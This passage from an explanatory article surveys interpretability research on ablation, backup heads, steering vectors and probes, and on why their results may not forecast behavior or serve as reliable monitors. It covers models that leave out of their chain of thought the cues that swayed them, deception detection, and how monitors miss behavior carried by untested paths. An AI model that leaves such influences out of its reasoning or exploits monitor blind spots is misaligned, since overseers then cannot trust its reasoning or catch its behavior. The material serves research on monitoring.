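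Wang and colleagues still used the circuit to make a successful forecast. The model finds the answer by ruling out the name that occurs twice, so they expected it to make more errors if both names occurred twice. When they inserted a sentence that repeated the correct name, such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the inserted sentence repeated John instead. They acknowledge that someone could have found such examples without knowing the circuit.

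McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair, which they called the Hydra effect, in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They ablated whole attention layers on 1,209 factual prompts. In their examples, a later attention layer increased its contribution, and later layers that normally lower the logit of the leading answer lowered it less. For ablations in the middle layers, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, the ablated layer's direct contribution explained 92% of the variation in how much the rest of the network compensated. The model showed self-repair even though it was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and that Wang and colleagues had suspected of causing backups.

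The amount of repair varies a good deal between models. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, ablated the heads that retrieve the name in six Pythia models, which differ in size but share their training data. They divided up the result as follows:

loss at the output = contribution removed − suppression released − backup response − normalization.

"Suppression released" refers to the effect of heads that normally lower the leading answer's logit but lower it less when that answer weakens. Normalization is the model's rescaling of its final activation. When the ablated heads had contributed 0.5 logits, the 410-million-parameter model recovered the whole loss and ended about 0.05 logits higher than it started. The 12-billion-parameter model still lost about 0.38 logits. A researcher relying on ablation would dismiss these heads in the small model and keep them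 in the large one, although their direct contribution was the same. Model size may not be the only influence, since McGrath and colleagues saw much more repair in a 7-billion-parameter model on a different task.

### Finding a backup before it is needed

A part that does nothing until another part fails is hard to find in the intact model. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, use a small construction to show that it can be impossible if researchers measure only one unit at a time:

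output = base + [q + (1 − q)b]w.

Here q is 1 while the primary unit works and 0 after it is removed, b is the activation of a backup unit, and w is the push toward the right answer. The activation of an irrelevant unit, n, doesn't appear in the formula. In the intact model, b and n are both 1.

While q is 1, the bracket equals 1 whatever the value of b, so ablating either b or n changes nothing, and both gradients are zero. Activations, gradients and single ablations are therefore identical for the two units. Once the primary unit is removed, the output becomes base + bw. Ablating b then removes the push toward the right answer, while ablating n still has no effect.

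The method that Gong and colleagues propose ablates every candidate head twice, with the primary heads in place and again without them:

score = effect without the primary heads − effect with them.

The effect is the size of the change in the model's logits, weighted by the tokens' original probabilities. A high score means the head matters more once the primary heads are removed.

In GPT-2 small, removing the three name movers lowered the margin between the names only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight known backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The score identified those backups with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best standard attribution method applied to the intact model. Ranking heads only by their effect after the removal gave 0.758. Gong and colleagues also removed 16 other sets of three heads that did similar damage. The AUROC averaged 0.40 across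 those sets, so the result depended on removing the name movers.

They also tested whether the heads they found carry out the repair. After removing the name movers, they held the eight top-scoring heads at their normal outputs so these heads could not respond. The margin fell by another 0.90, compared with 0.27 when they held eight random heads instead, though the result for random heads varied widely. Adding the eight top-scoring heads to an incomplete account of the circuit reduced a measure of its incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24.

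The evidence is weaker beyond this circuit. Gong and colleagues compared the score with measured repair in 12 further tests covering four mechanisms. The two agreed in direction in 11 of them, but the average rank agreement was only 0.123.

A correlational method, which looks for heads that are active together without removing any, identified the backups almost as well, scoring 0.93. To compare the methods causally, Gong and colleagues removed each method's eight heads along with the name movers and checked how closely the margin matched the result of removing the known backups. Their own method missed by 0.99 and the correlational one by 1.79. Random heads missed by 1.24, so their method had only a modest advantage on this test.

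Real backups may also be less hidden than the one in the construction. Those in GPT-2 small already contributed 0.57 to the margin before the ablation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that apparent self-repair is a steady response already present in the intact model. They had four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements true or false. Instead of deleting the one or two neurons that mattered most to the verdict, they changed the neurons' signal by degrees. The contribution of many later components followed a straight line:

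E(λ) = own + γλ.

The signal strength λ is 1 in the normal model, 0 when the neurons no longer distinguish true from false, and −1 when their signal is reversed. If the slope γ is negative, the component counteracts the neurons, and its contribution to the right verdict rises as their signal weakens. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the results at intermediate strengths fairly well, with R² between 0.65 and 0.91. In GPT-2 small's name circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the same law, all with negative slopes.

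If this law holds more widely, researchers could weaken a signal slightly, without removing it, to estimate how much a component will compensate. But Ahmad and colleagues chose their 81 components for promoting or suppressing words for truth and falsity, so the results don't show how much of a model behaves like this.

### Two paths to one behavior

Suppose a behavior occurs whenever path A or path B is active. In the tested cases where the behavior occurs, both paths are active in 90% and only A is active in the other 10%. Measuring A detects the behavior in all of these cases, but ablating A stops it only in the 10% where B is inactive. A researcher who kept only measures with a large ablation effect might discard A.

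Now suppose B was inactive during the tests. Ablating A stops the behavior every time, so A looks like an excellent measure. But in a new setting, B alone drives 40% of the cases, and a monitor on A misses all of those.

| Situation | Cases that ablating A stops | Cases that a monitor on A detects |
|---|---|---|
| Tests with both paths active in 90% of cases | 10% | 100% |
| Tests with B silent | 100% | 100% |
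| New setting, with B alone in 40% and A alone in 60% | 60% | 60% |

The ablation effect and the detection rate are different quantities:

ablation effect = P(A active and B silent | behavior)

detection rate = P(A active | behavior).

The effect of ablating head A depends on what its backup, head B, does on the test prompts. If B compensates for the loss of A, a useful measure of A can look unimportant. A fragile measure can look reliable if B is inactive during testing. Steering would correctly show in either set of tests that activating A is enough to produce the behavior, but it wouldn't reveal B.

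Automated searches for circuits run into the same problem. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) describes a toy network in which either of two heads is enough to produce the output. The paper's algorithm discards the first head it tries, because the second still works, and then has to keep the second. Another method tested in the paper discards both heads.

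Researchers can find such alternatives by restoring one part of a corrupted run and checking whether the behavior returns, instead of corrupting one part of a normal run. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves that restoring parts can recover all the inputs when any one is enough, but not when several have to work together. Corrupting parts has the opposite strength and weakness. Using both methods takes more runs, and neither will find a path that the test prompts never activate.

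### Moving a head's activation to another prompt

Even without a backup, a head that matters on one prompt may not do the same job on another. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested heads in three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using short questions about arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and times. The paper distinguishes four kinds of evidence:

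- **Necessity:** ablating the head harms one type of question more than the others.
- **Decodability:** a linear classifier can read task information from the head's activation.
- **Ablation reversal:** after an ablation, restoring the head's own activation on the same prompt repairs the damage.
- **Transfer:** moving the activation into a prompt that asks for a different operation makes the model perform the original operation.

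For example, Quirke took a head's activation from a question about adding times and put it into a question about subtracting them. If the head carried the choice of operation, the model should have shifted toward the addition answer. The heads in the table met the paper's criteria for necessity, decodability and ablation reversal but failed this transfer test. A repair of 1 means restoring the activation undid all the damage. The last column gives the change in the log-probability of the answer the original operation would give.

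| Model and question type | Head | Repair on the same prompt | Effect of transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, times | Layer 0, head 0 | 0.82 | +1.209, but +1.338 in the control |
| Llama, digits | Layer 0, head 5 | 1.00 | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparisons | Layer 8, head 11 | 0.95 | −0.21 |
| Llama, comparisons | Layer 6, head 4 | 1.04 | −0.02 |
| Mistral, dates | Layer 25, head 12 | 1.02 | +0.001 |
| Mistral, comparisons | Layer 8, head 1 | 0.95 | Controls moved about as much |

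In Qwen, the apparent transfer produced a rise of 1.209, but a control had an even larger effect. That control used an activation from a prompt that asked for the *same* operation in a different form, so the head seems to carry broad features of the prompt rather than the instruction to add. Other controls used prompts with the same answer but different operations, or put a prompt's own activation back into it.

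Some of these transfers may have failed because the head didn't carry the operation. A head could count as decodable if a classifier could, for example, tell arithmetic questions from questions about dates, even if it couldn't identify the particular operation. A classifier identified the particular comparison from the Mistral comparison head with only 4% accuracy. Accuracy for the Mistral dates head was 56%, but Quirke lists only two operations for dates, so random guessing between them would be right half the time. There was therefore little evidence that either head carried the operation.

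The transfer test could also miss a real signal. Quirke tried it with a vector already known to carry a task. The vector raised the success rate from 26.7% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but the rate stayed at zero when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite. The prompts in the head tests were also explicit, so other heads could still have obtained the requested operation from the prompt. If they did, this redundancy would have hidden the transfer's effect, as it can hide an ablation's. The full set of controls covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and question type.

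Huang and colleagues had more success moving activations between prompts, and their best forecasts of correct answers relied on doing so. They searched for directions that worked when swapped between prompts, whereas Quirke started with heads whose removal hurt performance. This suggests that researchers should test transfer directly if they want a measure to mean the same thing on new prompts. A head that fails this test might still help forecast behavior, since Quirke did not measure how well any head's activation does so.

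### Allowing for redundancy

Ablating several parts together can expose backups, but the number of combinations grows quickly. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found has 26 heads and therefore 2²⁶ subsets, or about 67 million, so they tested only a sample. The circuit appeared complete when they removed random subsets or whole groups of similar heads. But when they searched for difficult cases, they found subsets whose removal affected the circuit and the full model differently, by up to 87% of the original logit difference.

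Conditional co-ablation takes much less computation because it needs only two runs over the prompts for each candidate head, plus two more. With 48 prompts, scoring the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B took six minutes on a single GPU. However, researchers must specify the primary heads first, and the method can find only backups that respond when those heads are removed. If B is inactive because the test prompts don't require it, removing A won't activate it.

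Researchers can avoid searching for backups by reading the last token's activation after both name movers and backups have added to it. That reading captures the answer whichever heads supplied it. But a reading taken just before the output reveals little that the output doesn't, and it leaves a monitor little time to act. Later readings also worked better in Luikham's experiments, where deception was much easier to detect in the reply than at the end of the prompt.

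Later layers can also partly reverse a preference measured earlier in the network. In the four smaller Pythia models, Gupta and colleagues found that the preference for the correct name peaked partway through the network and then fell, so a measurement at the peak would have overstated the final preference. In the two larger models, the preference was strongest at the output.

Measuring several paths at once keeps the warning early. In the new setting of the two-path example, suppose the readings of A and B are each right 95% of the time, with independent errors. A monitor on A alone detects

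0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.59

of the cases. A monitor that raises an alarm when either reading is positive detects

1 − 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.95.

This costs extra false alarms, which rise from 5% to 9.75%. With ten such readings, they would reach 40%.

A trained probe can reduce this problem by combining the readings with weights instead of reacting to each one separately. Suppose two parts carry the same signal with equal but independent noise, and the average readings for positive and negative cases are 1.5 standard deviations apart. Either reading alone has an AUROC of 0.86, while their average has an AUROC of 0.93. A probe that pools redundant signals can therefore forecast better than any single causally validated part, even if nobody has intervened on the pooled direction.

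The advantage depends on the training data. If B was inactive in every training example, the probe won't learn to use it and will miss the same 40% of cases as a monitor on A. If something else in the data correlates with the behavior, the probe may rely on that instead. Ablation could help researchers choose which readings to include. They might discover B by removing A, then add B to the monitor even though it never varied in the ordinary data. Gong and colleagues did not test whether including the backups they found improves forecasts.

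## Steering effects that change from task to task

An ablation can matter on one prompt and not on another because of backups, and steering effects vary similarly. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. Developers can monitor this text for problems, but only if it mentions what led to the answer. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) steered chat models to mention hints that may have influenced their answers.

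The tests used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, GPQA (graduate-level science) and BBH (difficult reasoning tasks). Each prompt contained one of four cues pointing to a wrong option. The Stanford cue was a statement that a Stanford professor favored the option. The XML cue placed the option in what looked like question metadata, and the grader cue showed code that would mark it correct. The unethical cue was a statement that the model had gained unauthorized access to the answer. Another language model classified each chain of thought by whether it mentioned the cue.

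The main steering vectors were differences of means between responses that mentioned the cue and responses that did not. Nguyen and colleagues computed a separate vector for each combination of model, dataset and cue, and added it at every token the model wrote. They measured

change in acknowledgment = share of responses that start to mention the cue − share that stop.

With the Stanford cue, steering Gemma-3 12B raised acknowledgment by 26 percentage points on MMLU, 10 on BBH and 6 on GPQA. Steering had almost no effect in Gemma-3 4B, and in Qwen-3.5 9B it had a small effect only on GPQA.

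The researchers then tried each vector on other cues and datasets. Its effect depended mostly on where they applied it, not on where it came from. Across datasets, a vector's effect correlated at 0.97 with the effect of the test dataset's own vector, but only at 0.22 with its effect on the dataset it came from. Across cues, the correlations were 0.87 and 0.11. The two high correlations were inflated because the effects being compared were measured on the same questions. With separate questions they fell to 0.75 and 0.41, though noise from the smaller samples could explain the drop. In Qwen, vectors from BBH and MMLU did not raise acknowledgment on their original datasets but did raise it on GPQA, so anyone who validated them only on the original datasets would have discarded them.

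The table compares how well a probe detected acknowledgment on GPQA with how much steering changed it, in percentage points.

| Cue | Gemma 4B, AUROC | Change | Qwen 9B, AUROC | Change | Gemma 12B, AUROC | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 0.64 | +2 | 0.65 | +5 | 0.61 | +6 |
| XML | 0.67 | −7 | 0.70 | −2 | 0.64 | +4 |
| Grader | 0.69 | +2 | 0.64 | +6 | 0.66 | +1 |
| Unethical | 0.69 | −1 | 0.63 | −4 | 0.64 | +18 |

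Nguyen and colleagues found no relationship between probe AUROC and steering effect in any model. In Gemma 12B, the cue with the highest AUROC had the smallest steering effect. This is weak evidence that no relationship exists, because the AUROCs all lie between 0.61 and 0.70 and, with about 140 test responses each, have standard errors of roughly 0.05. They are also biased upward, since each comes from the layer that scored best on the test set. The other datasets provide stronger evidence. Probes in Qwen averaged 0.89 on MMLU, where steering with the Stanford cue had almost no effect.

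The study did not use the steering vectors as detectors, so it doesn't show whether vectors that steer well are also good detectors. It does show that vectors pointing in very different directions can have similar steering effects. Two of the four methods for building vectors trained them directly to make certain responses more likely. These vectors were almost perpendicular to the differences of means, with cosine similarities within 0.04 of zero, but had similar effects on acknowledgment. Measurements along perpendicular directions can disagree, and the steering results give no reason to prefer one direction over the other.

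An increase in mentions of the cue could also mean different things on different datasets. On MMLU, steering Gemma 12B cut the share of cue-following answers that did not mention the cue from 31% to 5%. On GPQA, with the same cue, that share fell only from 39% to 37%, and most of the added mentions came from responses that had not followed the cue.

### Steering that works backward

Two years earlier, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, had found large differences even between questions in the same dataset. They steered two older chat models on 40 multiple-choice datasets, most of them about personality or opinions. For each question, they measured

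m = logit of the answer that shows the trait − logit of the other answer

at seven steering strengths and fitted a line. A positive slope means that steering promotes the trait. In several datasets, almost half the questions had a negative slope, so the vector made the trait less likely. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) later put the share of such reversals at 3% to 50%, depending on the dataset.

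Answer labels explained part of the variation. Some datasets were easier to steer when the trait's answer was option A, others when it was option B. Suppose steering raises m by t because of the trait and also favors the letter A by a. Its total effect is t + a when A is the trait's answer and t − a when B is. If a is larger than t, steering lowers m on the half of a balanced dataset where B is the trait's answer, although the average effect, t, is still positive. Tan and colleagues had balanced the letters when they built the vectors, but this did not remove the bias.

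Steering still generalized fairly well at the level of whole datasets. When Tan and colleagues added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the trait, the rank correlation between the datasets' original and new steering effects was 0.89 in Llama-2-7b-Chat and 0.69 in Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. Vectors also tended to transfer better between prompts on which the unsteered model already behaved similarly, though the relationship was weak. This is inconvenient for forecasting, because new settings matter most when the model behaves differently in them.

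### Predicting where steering will work

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, studied 50 behaviors in Llama-3.1-8B. A language model scored how strongly each reply showed the behavior, from 0 to 100.

| Kind of behavior | Steering | Prompting the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types, such as pirates | 67.1 | 88.7 |
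| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak suggest that steering can amplify a disposition but can't supply the knowledge needed to imitate someone like Marie Curie. The order of the categories is uncertain, however, because character types reached higher peak scores than personality traits in their experiment on steering strength, and that is hard to reconcile with the category averages. Steered replies were also less relevant, with an average relevance score of 44, compared with about 80 for prompting.

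A larger separation between positive and negative training examples did not predict better steering (r = −0.045). It is unclear what this separation measures, because the paper describes it as a difference in both activations and trait scores. The consistency of the examples seems to matter more. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* found larger effects and fewer reversals when the differences within each pair of examples pointed in similar directions. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), vectors from easily steered datasets also needed fewer examples to reach a stable direction. Researchers can check both properties before steering.

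Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, predicted steering effects with the logit lens, which applies a model's final output step to an activation from an earlier layer. The predictor was the share of prompts on which the logit lens gave the right next token, taken at the layer where that share was highest. In each of five models, across 24 simple concepts with two possible answers each, this share had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect.

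Concepts that the logit lens could hardly read also barely responded to steering, which raised the correlation. Among concepts with a share above 0.1, the correlation was only about 0.5 in two models but stayed between 0.84 and 0.93 in three others. The result also depended on giving every concept the same kind of task. When Billa compared tasks with different formats and numbers of answers, the correlation was 0.18 and not statistically significant.

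Probe accuracy did not predict where steering would work in Gemma-2-2B. A linear probe was more than 93% accurate at every layer, but steering at early layers had no effect. Billa had to steer at layer 22 of 26 to make the model complete "Big Ben is located in" with a reference to Paris, because steering at the middle layer did nothing. A monitor could therefore detect the concept well before the layer where a causal test would succeed.

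Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) found a similar advantage for the logit lens in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*. For simple concepts, edits based on the logit lens changed a model's output more successfully than edits along probe directions or steering vectors. They suggest that the probes and vectors had picked up spurious correlations. They call the mismatch between reading and steering the "predict/control discrepancy", a term from Wattenberg and Viégas.

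### Pushes beyond the natural range

Language models don't respond linearly to steering. On MMLU with the Stanford cue, steering Gemma-3 12B at strengths of 2.5, 5 and 7.5 raised acknowledgment by 28, 26 and 28 points. In Bas and Novak's tests, trait scores rose with strength and then fell. If a behavior's probability were linear in the measure's reading x, p = a + bx, small and large pushes would have the same effect per unit of x. That effect would also match the difference per unit between ordinary prompts with different readings, as long as nothing else varied with x.

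Suppose instead that the probability of a behavior is

p = σ(2(x − 4)),

and that x lies between −1 and 1 on ordinary prompts.

| Situation | x | Probability of the behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest natural value | −1 | 0.005% |
| Middle of the natural range | 0 | 0.03% |
| Highest natural value | 1 | 0.25% |
| Steering adds 5 at the middle | 5 | 88% |

Steering along the direction greatly changes the behavior, which shows that the direction is causal. But even a perfect measurement of x would never justify forecasting more than a 0.3% chance of the behavior. If x is equally likely to take any value in its range, the behavior occurs in about six of every 10,000 prompts.

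The AUROC could conceal this. Higher values of x make the behavior somewhat less rare, so the few positive cases have higher x than the negative ones 77% of the time. That ranking has little practical value here. If the behavior has another common cause, unrelated to x, that produces it in 10% of prompts, the AUROC of x falls to 0.50, which is no better than chance.

A causal direction can also forecast badly because another variable reverses its effect. Let

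p = σ(2sx),

where x is equally often −1 or 1, and s is 1 in some contexts and −1 in others. When s is 1, raising x from −1 to 1 takes the probability from 12% to 88%. When s is −1, it does the opposite.

| Contexts with the effect reversed | Average effect of raising x | AUROC of x |
|---|---|---|
| None | +76 points | 0.88 |
| 20% | +46 points | 0.73 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.50 |
| 80% | −46 points | 0.27 |

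A researcher who tested the direction with 20% of contexts reversed would find a large positive effect and might keep the direction as a monitor. If most contexts were reversed in use, the monitor would rank prompts worse than chance. At 50%, the average effect is zero, so the researcher would reject x even though it has an effect in every context. A classifier that multiplied x by s would have an AUROC of 0.88 in every row. A linear probe could not compute this product, because no weighted sum of x and s equals it.

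### Routes that ordinary inputs do not use

In the threshold example, steering works by pushing a variable beyond its usual values. An interchange intervention should avoid this, because it copies a value that the model computed on a real input. But *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that copying only part of an activation can still produce a combination of values that no ordinary input produces.

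Their argument involves two perpendicular directions. A disconnected direction differs between the two inputs but has no effect on the output. A dormant direction can change the output but has the same value on both inputs. A search for the best direction to swap may find a mixture:

v = (disconnected + dormant) / √2.

Suppose the activation, written as (disconnected value, dormant value), is (2, 0) on the source input and (0, 0) on the base input. The projections onto v are √2 and 0, so the swap adds √2 × v, and the base activation becomes (1, 1). The dormant value is now 1, although it was 0 on both inputs. The output changes as if v carried the concept that distinguishes the two inputs.

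A monitor that reads v on ordinary inputs would detect only the disconnected value, because the dormant one stays at 0. It would therefore measure only a correlate, even though v had passed a causal test.

Makelov and colleagues found a direction of this kind in the indirect object identification task. It lay in a layer of neurons that earlier work had found to contribute almost nothing to the task, yet swapping it changed the answer as though it held the position of a name. They don't reject the method as a whole. They also found a direction elsewhere that appeared to carry the position, and they confirmed its role with further experiments.

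Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, dispute that these cases are illusions. They argue that the definition would also rule out intuitive and desirable explanations, and attribute the examples found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions. The objection to the definition is somewhat persuasive, since almost any direction in such a layer has a part that affects the output and a part that does not. For forecasting, whether the part that affects the output varies on ordinary inputs matters more than whether these cases are called illusions.

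One check is to copy the whole activation as well. In the example, this gives (2, 0), and the output stays the same because the dormant value is still 0. Copying only along v adds 1 to the dormant value, while copying only along the remaining direction subtracts 1, so the two effects cancel. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves that the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole when the changes are small enough for a linear approximation. A part can then have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest changes the output in the opposite direction.

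Directions from distributed alignment search often have larger effects than copying the whole activation, and on the *CausalGym* tasks they typically score two to three times as high. Tanyel and Ayvaz trace most of this excess to a training objective that keeps rewarding larger effects. When they changed the objective to match the effect of replacing the whole input, the excess just before the output mostly disappeared across 14 models. A very large interchange effect is therefore no reason to expect an especially good forecast.

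### Counting shapes in an image model

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared causal influence and readability throughout a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and treats each as a token. An extra token, CLS, gathers information for the final answer. The model counted one to ten black shapes and was correct on every test image, so a probe that reads the true count also predicts the model's answer.

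One experiment used an image with shapes A and B and another with only A. Copying A's activation from the first image into the second changed the model's count from 1 to 2, but only in the middle layers. A looked the same in both images, so its activation must have held some information about the rest of the image. In the middle layers, linear probes could decode the count only weakly from shape tokens. In the final layers, the probes decoded it with more than 90% accuracy, but copying the tokens' activations no longer changed the model's count.

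The CLS token showed a similar mismatch. Probes read the count from it with about 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but copying it changed the answer only in the final layers. Huang and Chang suggest that the middle layers are still writing information from the shapes into this token. If so, later layers could correct a copied value, much as backup heads compensate for an ablation.

On these images, probes forecast the model's answer better from activations that had no effect when copied than from those that did. The causal tokens may have given weaker forecasts because each carries only part of the count. For example, copying one shape's activation from an image with three shapes into an image that contained only that shape raised the answer from 1 to 2, never to 3. However, Huang and Chang studied a single network on artificial images, and they tested the probes only on images like those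 used to train them. Probes on the tokens with no causal effect might forecast less well on unfamiliar images.

### Testing a direction where it will be read

A forecaster can make a steering test more relevant by limiting it to values that occur naturally in the new setting. The forecaster records the readings on ordinary prompts from that setting, then steers only between, say, their 5th and 95th percentiles. In the threshold example, moving x from −0.9 to 0.9 raises the probability of the behavior by only 0.2 percentage points, so the test would show that x has little effect within its natural range.

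The next step is to compare steered prompts with unsteered ones that have the same reading. Suppose the behavior occurs in 30% of unsteered prompts with a high reading and 10% of those with a low one. If steering low-reading prompts to the high value also produces a rate of about 30%, the reading probably reflects something that drives the behavior. If the rate only reaches 12%, most of the difference probably comes from other features that accompany the reading. The reading may still forecast the behavior well, but only while those features still accompany it.

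Both tests need separate results for each context, such as the dataset, the type of cue or the position of the answer. Researchers should also count the cases that changed in each direction. On GPQA with the grader cue, steering Gemma-3 12B made about 15% of responses start mentioning the cue and about 15% stop, so the net change was near zero even though nearly a third of responses changed.

Estimating the effect separately for each context takes more data. With the Stanford cue on GPQA, Nguyen and colleagues had 139 responses from this model, and the 90% interval around the 6-point effect was 9 points either way. Dividing those responses between two equally common contexts would widen each interval to about 13 points either way, so even a moderate reversal could go unnoticed.
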